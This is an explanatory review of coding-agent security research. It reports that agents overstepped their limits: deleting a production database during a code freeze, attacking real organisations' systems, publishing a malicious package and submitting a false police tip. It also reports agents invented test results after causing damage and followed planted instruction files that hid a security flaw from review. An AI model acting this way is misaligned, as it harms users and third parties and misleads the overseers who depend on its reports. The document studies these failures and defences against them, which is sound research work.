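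Developers can keep an agent from installing packages whose names it invented by limiting it to an approved list, without waiting for a model that never invents names. The list would not help if a package already on it became malicious, as in NVIDIA's test, where a dependency rewrote Codex's instruction file.

### Agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline automatically tests, builds or publishes software, often whenever someone proposes a change. Some pipelines now include an agent that reviews proposed changes or answers bug reports. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of public GitHub projects that found about 30,300 pipeline files referring to Anthropic's agent for this purpose, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. Anyone with an account can propose a change to a public project or file a bug report, so strangers can write directly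 to the agent, and there may be no developer watching when it reads their text.

GitInject tests these agents on GitHub's real system. For each test, it creates a temporary project, installs a pipeline, submits the attack, checks the result and deletes the project. Isbarov and colleagues tried 11 attacks on five pipelines that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times. They tested only pipelines that start without human approval. They used the published settings for all but Google's pipeline, where they changed the trigger so that outsiders' proposals would run with access to the project's secrets.

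At least one serious attack succeeded against every provider, and success depended heavily on where the hostile text was. Six of the nine models in the main comparison refused every attack in the description of a change or in a bug report. But a proposed change can also include an instruction file, which the harnesses loaded as trusted guidance from the project's owner even though the owner had not yet accepted the change. Seven of the nine models followed both attacks tried this way. In one direct comparison, Google's models never handed over a secret key when the request was in the description, but the same request in an instruction file worked in all five runs.

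Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both. One of the seven models that followed an attack, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024 and is only of historical interest. Newer models may help, but the problem starts with the harness, which gives a stranger's file the owner's authority. The samples are also small, so an attack that failed five times out of five could still succeed in up to 43% of attempts.

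One of the attacks kept Claude from reporting a flaw during code review, without stealing anything or running any commands. The proposed change included a subtle flaw in security code and an instruction file with directions for the reviewer to leave that kind of code to a separate security team. Claude reported only unrelated problems. When the researchers removed the file, Claude reported the flaw.

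Bug reports can carry attacks too. Cline's pipeline responded to anyone who mentioned it in a comment, and a report that looked like a routine diagnostic request got the agent to list the owner's private projects in its reply. That test also used GPT-4o mini, so it is weak evidence about current models. Attempts to steal an access token through a bug report failed against the pipelines that used Claude and Gemini. Letting strangers call the agent is a design fault with any model, but the owner can fix it by accepting requests only from project members.

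Testing on GitHub's real system revealed attacks that simulators missed. GitHub's standard step for downloading a project can leave an access token on the machine, and some of the attacks stole that token, which simulated test environments don't have. Isbarov and colleagues compared live results with three simulators on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. The attack succeeded on the real system in 14 of them. AgentDojo missed 10 of those 14, and the other two simulators missed them all.

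Simulation can also produce false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack through error logs that would replace a published release with unreviewed code. The attack worked all five times from the owner's account but failed from an outsider's account because GitHub never started the pipeline.

The researchers then tested defences on the nine attacks that arrive through proposed changes, and on five ordinary review tasks to see what each defence cost:

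| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Not leaving GitHub's access token on the machine | 5 | 6 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Removing Markdown files, the usual format for instruction files | 4 | 3 |
| These three defences together | 4 | 2 |
| Reviewing only trusted contributors' changes | 4 | 0 |
| All four defences together | 3 | 0 |

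The access-token fix is a one-line change that had no drawbacks in these tests, so every project has reason to make it. Reviewing only trusted contributors' changes stopped all nine attacks, but it denies the service to outsiders and would not stop a hostile instruction file that someone had already accepted into the project. Removing Markdown files is also an incomplete defense, because harnesses can load instructions in other formats. Isbarov and colleagues reported the confirmed flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing the attacks, so some of these pipelines may since have changed.

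Build pipelines were exposed to changes from strangers long before they included agents. The usual precaution is to withhold the project's secrets from code that the owner has not accepted. This still protects some keys, but it cannot protect the review, because an agent with no secrets and no way to run commands can still tell the owner that a flawed change is safe.

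## How often is the code that agents write itself vulnerable?

Even when nobody attacks a coding agent and every command it runs is safe, the code it delivers may contain a flaw that someone exploits once the program is in use. Published rates for such flaws range from under 3% to 100%, mostly because researchers count different things.

### What counts as a weakness

Researchers usually sort these flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue from MITRE. Each numbered entry describes a type of mistake, such as writing a password into the code (CWE-798), rather than a flaw in a particular product.

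CWE-190, integer overflow, is a simple example. Suppose a program asks the user how many numbers to store, multiplies the answer by four because each number takes up four bytes, and reserves that much memory. A 32-bit calculation cannot hold a result above about 4.3 billion, so past that limit the result starts again from zero. If the user enters 1,073,741,825, the result is 4. The program then reserves room for one number but writes more than a billion, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who controls the count may be able to crash the program or take it over. A one-line check that rejects very large counts prevents this.

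### How existing flaws spread into new code

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) studies whether agents copy flaws already in a project. The researchers gave an agent the same task several times, changing only how secure the project's other code was. They tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

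In the first experiment, Opus 5, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote small web services. The 96 tasks covered 24 services, each in four programming frameworks. The project contained either no other services or up to five finished ones, in secure or insecure versions, and the new service did not depend on them. An attempt succeeded only if the service worked and withstood a set of real attacks. Insecure existing services lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

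The second experiment used all five models and 20 tasks from established C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed code where a memory flaw had once occurred and asked the agent to rewrite it from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or lacked it. The researchers then built the program and gave it an input known to trigger the original flaw.

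Success rates averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure, with drops of 25 to 49 points across the models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. In one task from OpenSC, a smart card software project, the model read a file that did nearly the same job and copied its safety check. When the researchers removed the check from that file, the model left it out of the new code too.

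The 35-point gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones, and the second experiment had no neutral version of the project to separate the two. In the first experiment, which did have a neutral version, good examples accounted for more than half of the gap. The C and C++ tasks all involved places where a programmer had already made a mistake, so 42% is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary work. The researchers required only that this code compile, so some of the "secure" attempts may not have worked.

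Agents seem to copy specific patterns without becoming careless in general, because flaws in neighbouring services had little effect when they were of a type that could not occur in the new service. Instructions changed how much the agents copied. Asking them to follow the project's existing style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them about existing bugs, or reminding them to follow good security practice, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. In the first experiment, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring services, so it probably made agents rely less on all existing code.

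After three of the models had written vulnerable code, Sun and colleagues asked them whether it contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, their answers cited similar flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence by itself, but here it agrees with the experiment. The models rarely warned the user without being asked. Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its vulnerable attempts and Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three never did.

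Sun and colleagues argue that each copied flaw gives later agents another bad example, so a project's security could steadily decline. However, they measured only one step of that process. Good patterns spread too, so a project whose owners fix old flaws could improve in the same way.

### Why the published rates differ

In April, Blain and Noiseux (2026) reported a much higher figure in *Broken by Default*. They gave seven models 500 security-sensitive prompts each, and their analyser flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 answers. The analyser looks for risky patterns and, for some of them, uses a solver to search for an input that would make the code fail. The solver found such an input for 1,055 answers, about 30% of the total.

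Blain and Noiseux call these 1,055 flaws "formally proven", meaning the analyser proved that a bad input exists for each one. That is stronger evidence than a pattern match, but an attacker may have no way to supply the input in a finished program. For integer overflow, the analyser also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers calculate memory sizes with 64-bit numbers, which have ample room for the result in the example above. Blain and Noiseux tested seven of the findings by running the code and confirmed six, including four memory errors.

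The average depends as much on the mix of prompts as on the method of proof. The analyser flagged 87% of answers to prompts about integer arithmetic but 25% of those about cryptography. The models worked from a single prompt, with no project to read and no chance to test their code. Blain and Noiseux left out more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and two of the seven they tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes the analyser, so they benefit if the problem looks large and other tools look weak.

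Their design resembles that of a well-known 2022 study by Pearce and colleagues, in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions across 89 scenarios were vulnerable. That figure is now out of date because it describes an early code completion tool, and the scenarios were chosen for their risk.

Studies of real projects find lower rates. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined about 302,600 commits, or saved changes, that carried an AI tool's name in 6,299 public projects. The researchers ran static analysis, which examines code without running it, before and after each commit. Depending on the tool, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue. But 89.3% of the issues were "code smells", such as untidy structure, which make code harder to maintain. The rest were ordinary bugs and security problems. Of the issues the researchers tracked, 22.7%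 were still in the latest version of the project.

Other researchers measure the share of files that contain a weakness. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, found at least one CWE weakness in 12.1% of the AI-written files in its collection. In the same scan, Copilot's Python code had one weakness per 1,739 lines, which sounds far less alarming.

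| Study | What it counted | What made it count as flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blain and Noiseux | Answers to security-sensitive prompts | Flagged by the firm's own analyser | 55.8% |
| Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts to rewrite code where a flaw had occurred | A known input triggered the flaw, or the code did not build | 9% near secure code, 58% near insecure code |
| *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* | Files in public projects | At least one CWE match | 12.1% |
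| Liu and colleagues | Commits in public projects | Any new issue, mostly code smells | 7.5% to 14.8% |

The reviewer's instructions can also determine the result. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had three chatbots write nine short office scripts and asked Claude Code to list no more than five security problems in each. It listed exactly five for every script, 45 in all. Some were minor, such as leftover code that never runs. The finding that 100% of the scripts had security problems therefore mainly shows that a model asked for up to five problems will find five.

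### Do agents do worse than human programmers?

None of the rates above answers this, because people write vulnerable code too. Four studies include a human comparison, and they disagree.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents and people between December 2024 and July 2025. Suspicious patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a typical human one, so there was far more code in which a pattern could appear. Per line, the differences between agents and people were negligible. Kraishan searched for simple text patterns, which cannot show that a flaw is exploitable.

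Newer data are less favourable to agents. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security findings per line of source code as human commits, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. The "human" commits probably include some unlabelled AI-written code, which would make the real difference larger.

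*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which studied agent sessions that developers chose to publish, shows the widest gap between agent-written and human-written code. It reports 0.47 new security findings per 1,000 lines when an agent wrote at least 99% of the code, 0.15 when person and agent shared the work, and 0.12 when the person wrote all of it. The rate across all commits was 0.13, so code written almost entirely by agents must account for only a few percent of the lines, even though it came from 41% of the sessions. The human figure may therefore depend on a few very large commits, perhaps of imported code, and the true gap could be much smaller than fourfold.

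Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, made the closest like-for-like comparison of human and model code. They took 787,562 functions (small units of code) that people had written and had three families of models write each one from its description. In Java, the static analyser flagged 3.0% of the human functions and 6.1% to 19.6% of the models'. The models also did worse in Python, by a smaller margin. In C, the human code had more severe findings than any model's, mainly because people made more memory errors. Most of these models date from before 2025 and none worked as an agent, so the results don't show how current agents perform, but they do show that the comparison between people and models can depend on the programming language.

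Xia and Miller's study is the best guide to current agents, because it is recent, compares code within the same projects and adjusts for code length. It suggests that agents write somewhat more flaws per line than people do, especially severe ones, although it too relies on static analysis and did not test whether the flaws were exploitable. Even an agent that makes mistakes at the same rate as a person will add three times as many flaws if it writes three times as much code.

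### Which methods find these flaws?

Static analysis is practical to run on every change, and its findings can help an agent repair its own code. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 risky prompts. A second model reviewed each program, and the first model then revised it. This reduced the findings from two static analysers by 42% on average, or by 57% when the first model also saw the analysers' original findings. The 57% figure overstates the improvement because the same analysers were used to guide the repairs and measure the result. Depending on the model and set-up, 15% to 22% of the repairs also introduced a new type of finding, so developers need to scan again after each fix.

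Static analysers also miss flaws. On an earlier set of 250 answers, six common tools together missed 88 of the 90 flaws that Blain and Noiseux had proved with their solver. Most tools do not work through the arithmetic that reveals an integer overflow. They may also give no warning when nothing shows that an outsider can control the count, which would be a reasonable choice. A clean scan therefore rules out only the patterns that the tool checks for.

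Security tests run the finished program and attack it, as Sun and colleagues did with the web services. A successful attack is firm evidence of a flaw, but a failed one rules out only that attack. Some fixed test sets take their cases from the same CWE list.

Review can catch flaws that do not match a known pattern. Models recognised their own flaws in 69.9% of cases in the ETH Zurich study and 78.7% in Blain and Noiseux's, so a separate review step after the code is written seems worthwhile. But both studies tested models only on code already known to be vulnerable, so the figures do not measure how often a model would report a flaw in safe code. Real reviewers also have to find the flaw among unrelated edits. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a more realistic test in which the reviewing agent gets the complete change that introduced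 a real vulnerability.

Simulated attacks on an agent mostly miss vulnerabilities in the code it writes, because they test for harmful actions by the agent itself. AIShellJack, for example, records which commands the agent runs. An agent that leaves a safety check out of its code runs no harmful command, so the test doesn't detect the flaw, which an attacker could later exploit in the program.

The two risks overlap when an attacker wants the agent to write vulnerable code. Sun and colleagues point out that someone could plant insecure code in a project for agents to copy, though they did not test this. An attack simulation could include this case only if the tester also checked the security of the code the agent delivered.

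## What harm has been recorded, and how often was there an attacker?

Public records of harm involving AI agents contain almost as many cases without an attacker as with one. The main evidence is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which lists 487 attacks, accidents and security flaws disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The registry includes browsing agents, office assistants and some physical machines as well as coding agents.

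Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. They included a record in their registry only if they could open its source and quote a passage establishing the event. One person assigned the labels and a second checked them all, but the second could see the first's choices, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would agree. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which may have affected what they looked for.

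### Harm and proof that harm is possible

Kumar and colleagues count realized harm only when a real party suffered a consequence. If researchers prove that an attack works on a live product but nobody is harmed, they class it as demonstrated capability. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out a user's data without the user clicking anything in the email. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer, so they class the case as demonstrated.

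They also sort the records by how each event became public:

| Class | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: no adversary set it off | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a flaw in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration: researchers staged the attack | 86 | 3 |

Of the 184 records with realized harm, 92 came from attacks in the wild and 87 from failures with no adversary. The second number needs adjusting before it can be applied to coding agents, because 44 of the 92 safety failures involved systems without generative AI, mostly physical machines. Among the 81 records of realized harm in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, attacks in the wild narrowly outnumbered safety failures, 44 to 34.

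### Why these counts cannot give a failure rate

The share of harm in each class mostly reflects what makes people publish. The 92 cases without an attacker are all published failures, and people seldom publish near misses or tasks that an agent finishes without trouble. So 87 out of 92 does not mean that an agent has a 95% chance of doing damage when nobody is attacking it. Security researchers, on the other hand, publish flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which is why only 2 of the 199 responsible disclosures involved harm.

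Calculating a failure rate would also require the total number of tasks that agents carried out, which the registry does not have. Eighty-seven harmful failures would be alarming in a thousand tasks but close to nothing in a billion. Researchers can get a rate by putting an agent in the same situation many times, as they do when they rebuild past incidents under controlled conditions.

Each record also counts once, whether it describes a malware campaign with thousands of victims or a single deleted database. A few prolific publishers affect the figures too. Realized harm makes up 24% of the records in which a generative AI agent acted, but 31% without the largest source, an independent research site, and 40% without the ten largest.

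Autonomy may well raise the risk of harm, but these data can't establish that it does. Harm appears in 8% of the records for agents that needed approval for important actions and in 54% of those for fully autonomous agents. But the first group contains only two records of attacks in the wild or safety failures, and the second contains 33. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue to give every level of autonomy the same mix of record classes, the shares with harm were 41% and 45%.

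The registry is more useful for checking what a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a fixed test set of 1,054 cases. Every case starts with an attacker's text, so none resembles the 92 safety failures.

### What agents do to people's files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower problem, the damage that agents do to files on the user's own machine. It is based on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them about coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any effect.

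The 207 incidents and exploits break down as follows, leaving out cases where the answer was unknown:

- Harmful writes, such as replacing real code with placeholders, made up 44%. Deletion made up 39% and leaked secrets 17%.
- In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project to system files, personal files or credentials.
- In 40%, the user could not fully recover. Of these, 23 percentage points were total losses and 17 were partial ones.

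Many of the mistakes were simple. One agent tried to delete a file named with a tilde, which the command line reads as the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. Another was supposed to delete only the files it had created but deleted all the project's code.

Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%. But 83% of users noticed the damage immediately.

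Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes across all 290 reports, allowing more than one cause for each. The model chose a wrong action in 130 and failed to follow the user's instructions in 56. Prompt injection was a cause in 21, or about 7%. Weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218. In 77 of those, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not the terminal, so an agent that could not read or delete a file with those tools could do it through the terminal.

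Attacks make up more than half of the harm by generative agents in the registry but only a small part of this study. The sources probably explain much of the difference. Zhong and colleagues took 205 of their 290 reports from GitHub issues, where users typically report bugs. A user whose home folder has vanished will complain there, but may never find out that an attacker has copied a password. In the 8% of cases where the affected user stayed unaware, the reports came from security researchers. Kumar and colleagues searched security advisories and threat intelligence, where attacks are much more likely to appear. We can't determine the true proportion of attacks from either collection, but both contain too many accidents to treat accidents as a minor issue.

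Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In a test on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. Holding changes back doesn't prevent password leaks, so the system also asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files.

### The Replit database deletion

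In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, an online service for building and running software, reportedly deleted a live production database, the one the working product depends on. The project was under a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and the agent had repeated instructions not to make changes. According to Kumar and colleagues, it issued several consequential commands without separate approval for each while working on a coding task from the user. They do not mention an attacker.

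The agent had been told what not to do but still had the access to do it, and any other protections in place did not stop the deletion.

Zhong and colleagues found two common ways for such an instruction to fail. In 38 of their reports the agent ignored it, and in 28 the harness had dropped it while shortening a long conversation. Either could explain a case like Replit's. A better model may fix the first problem but not the second, because the instruction is no longer in its prompt. Withdrawing the agent's permission to change the database during the freeze would work in both cases.

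This was a single event more than a year ago, so it doesn't show how often today's agents would do the same.

### Claude models on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a different kind of accident, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests that were meant to be sealed off. The company found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

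The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

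Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it changed its assessment and added a fourth incident, from January. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped its attack only by luck, because it continued in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing its task.

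These are poor examples of ordinary coding work because the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic's later instructions to outside testers are more widely useful. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends phrasing limits as orders, such as "do not use the internet", because a claim that there is no internet may turn out to be false. It also recommends checking that the task can be solved, since agents look for other routes when it can't.

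The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder but closer to everyday use. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and that on one of them, a police site, it submitted a false tip about a murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police system marked the tip as spam.

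In another test, Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool, then found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation. Anthropic calls this pattern "persistence", where the model works around a restriction when it should stop. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary quotes the company as saying the cases had "minimal real-world impact". But the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting their case unacceptable.

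### What an agent was asked to do, and what it can do

Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), who work at the security company Bluebear Security, distinguish an agent's mandate from its effective authority in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*. This distinction helps describe what many of these cases have in common. The mandate is what the agent may do, according to the available evidence, such as the user's instructions, company policy and approved exceptions. Effective authority is what the agent can bring about with its tools, credentials and network access, after allowing for any controls that actually block it.

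The code freeze at Replit narrowed what the agent was allowed to do, but the agent still had enough access to delete the database. In the police tip case, it was unclear what the model was allowed to do, because nobody had said whether it could submit forms.

The title refers to CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw in a product its own number so that companies can find and patch it. A gap between mandate and authority can exist when every product works as designed, and then there is nothing to patch. Salomon and colleagues want security teams to track such gaps anyway. They would open a record when four conditions hold:

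1. The set-up lasts longer than a single session.
2. It applies to work that the company expects agents to do.
3. The agent can cause something consequential.
4. That effect goes beyond the mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to trace and control it.

Their example comes from a team in which three developers had switched off approval prompts on machines that also held credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The developers had just created these tables as temporary ones and meant to rebuild them, so the team lost nothing. But no control in the set-up distinguished temporary tables from critical ones, so the same agents could have deleted customer records on another day. A catalogue of incidents would have contained no warning of this, because the team had no incident to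 report.

An alarm for that command would not solve the problem, because the agent might copy a credential or change a server during its next task. Salomon and colleagues recommend giving agents read-only access to production by default, with temporary extra permission for tasks that need it. The team would close the record only after testing every affected machine and confirming that the agent could no longer delete production tables without a separate check. These restrictions would also limit an attacker who took over the agent, but not one who bypassed the model entirely, as in the case of the tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace.

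The evidence for the idea is thin. Salomon and colleagues present one anonymised case and have not released its records. They also acknowledge that existing security guidance already warns about excessive permissions. The mandate is the harder part to establish, because a developer who asks for a bug fix rarely says whether the agent may restart a server or clear a table. Salomon and colleagues would mark such actions as unknown and have someone review them, which could bring back many of the approval prompts the three developers had switched off.

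## How is a successful attack counted?

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker achieves the goal. Two teams can run the same attacks on the same coding agent and publish very different rates, because the rate depends on what they count as success, how they check for it and how many tries they allow.

### Refusing, failing and doing harm

An agent that receives a harmful request may refuse it, accept it but fail to carry it out, or do the damage. Researchers call the share of refusals the rejection rate. An attack on a coding agent succeeds only if the agent accepts the request and writes code that works. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that MetaGPT, a system in which several models work together on software, rejected 2.5% of risky requests and did the intended damage in 25%. In the remaining 73% or so, it accepted the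 request but failed to carry it out.

In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked agents to write malware, then applied four checks to each result to find out where such attacks fail. The agents started from an empty folder, a single unfinished malicious file, or a malicious project with one function missing. Each column below counts only cases that passed the previous check.

| Starting point | Agent complied | Output was harmful | Harmful code had valid syntax | Harmful code ran without errors |
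|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| Single file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Whole project | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

In the single-file runs, the agents had to replace a placeholder in the file. At least one attempt failed in about half of the runs, and in 11% the agent never succeeded. Most of the single-file failures were unrelated to caution. About half of the models date from 2024 and are only of historical interest. An agent that was better at programming and just as willing to help would do more damage, so failed execution is not a reliable safeguard.

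Even the last column is an imperfect count of harm, because a program can finish without errors and steal nothing, or delete a folder and then crash.

Refusals can also be temporary. When the request was openly malicious, the same models produced harmful code 1.6 times as often, on average, inside an agent as on their own. In the records that Saha and colleagues examined, a model would refuse, the harness would prompt it to continue, and the model would then treat the request as a demonstration and write the program. A tester who scored only the first reply would have recorded a refusal. GPT-4.1 was an exception. Its rate of harmful code fell from 34% to 15% inside the agent, because it often stopped to ask questions that nobody answered.

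A model can refuse a request in its reply and still act on it. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a model that said it had to follow data protection rules and, in the same turn, made the forbidden request for clinical data. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching harmful requests with and without tools, in fields such as finance and healthcare. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The versions with tools also named the tool to use, so the difference in wording may explain part of the gap.

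An agent may have a low attack success rate because it does very little. The model with the lowest rate in that study, Command R 7B, called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Testers therefore also need to report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. This matters even more for prompt injection, where the right response is to ignore the planted text and finish the user's job.

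### Keywords, judges and state checks

The simplest way to score an attack is to search the reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and count any reply without one as a success. This leaves no category for attacks the agent attempts but fails to carry out, so in the RedCodeAgent tests that Guo and colleagues scored by keyword, the success and rejection rates always add up to 100%. Keyword matching also misses successful attacks in which the agent apologises and then runs the command.

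Many researchers instead ask a language model to judge each result. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four such judges with human verdicts on 596 chatbot answers. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful answers that it catches. The one judge trained for the task had 84% precision and 97% recall. The other three, all small general-purpose models, had 81% to 94% precision, but their recall was 65%, 17% and 6%.

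People considered about 45% of these answers harmful. Based on Gao's figures, the trained judge would give an attack success rate of about 53% for the same answers, while the three general models would give 36%, 8% and 3%. Putting one sentence of refusal in front of a harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of the general models' correct verdicts. Larger models with better instructions would probably do better, but Gao did not test any.

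Judges trained for safety work can also be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four published judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had marked as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result describes performance on difficult cases, not overall accuracy.

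Both studies suggest multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For Gao's trained judge, this lowers 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. It does nothing for a judge that reports 3% because it misses most of the harm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the full relationship:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

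The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. Recall and the false-positive rate can both vary from one target to another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mix of false positives and missed successes differs between the systems. A tester comparing two agents therefore has to check the judge's recall and false-positive rate on both.

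Judges do much better when they can see what the agent did. In *SynChain* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, the judge received evidence from each run and agreed with people on 96 of 100 runs. In the other four, it counted a failed attack as a success.

A state check is based on what happened in the sandbox, regardless of what the agent wrote. If the attack was meant to delete a file, a script looks for the file. If it was meant to steal a secret, a test server records whether the secret arrived, as in Zhu and colleagues' study of poisoned projects. This is the most direct evidence of harm, but it covers only the harm the tester thought to look for. An agent that reached the same goal by another route, or did other damage along the way, could pass the check. The sandbox may also lack something the attack needs, like the GitHub access token missing from the simulators in the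 GitInject comparison.

Automatic checks can raise false alarms and go out of date. Gupta and colleagues used fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls, and the rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) describes a browser test in which the scoring program checked for a bank balance of $12,450 but the page showed $8,432.67, so agents that read the page correctly failed the task.

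For coding agents, a state check is the best choice when the attacker's goal is specific. A judge can then read the full record of commands to look for harm that the check does not cover.

### One success in how many tries?

Suppose a tester attacks ten test cases 20 times each. Twelve of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over four test cases. In three of those four, the first success comes within five tries.

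- **Success per attempt** is 12 out of 200, or 6%.
- **Success per test case within a budget** of five tries is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Researchers often write this as ASR@5.
- **The share of scenarios ever broken** is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

Researchers call all of these the attack success rate, which leads to unfair comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another, but it had allowed the first method 392 answers per request and the second only one. They also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to a version of Llama 2, a model from 2023. With 50 tries each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model.

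Even a very low success rate per attempt can add up over many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 200 of them all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some test cases are easier to break than others. When the chances differ between test cases, applying the formula to the average always gives too high a figure. For example, an average of 0.5% could mean that half of the test cases have a 1% chance of breaking per attempt and the other half never break. Two hundred attempts would then break about 43% of all test cases, but the formula gives 63%. If one test case in 200 always breaks and the rest never do, 200 attempts break no more test cases than a single attempt.

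Attempts on the same test case also affect one another. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who keeps rewording the same bad idea will succeed less often. The target may also react to earlier attempts. For example, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the developer after repeated blocks.

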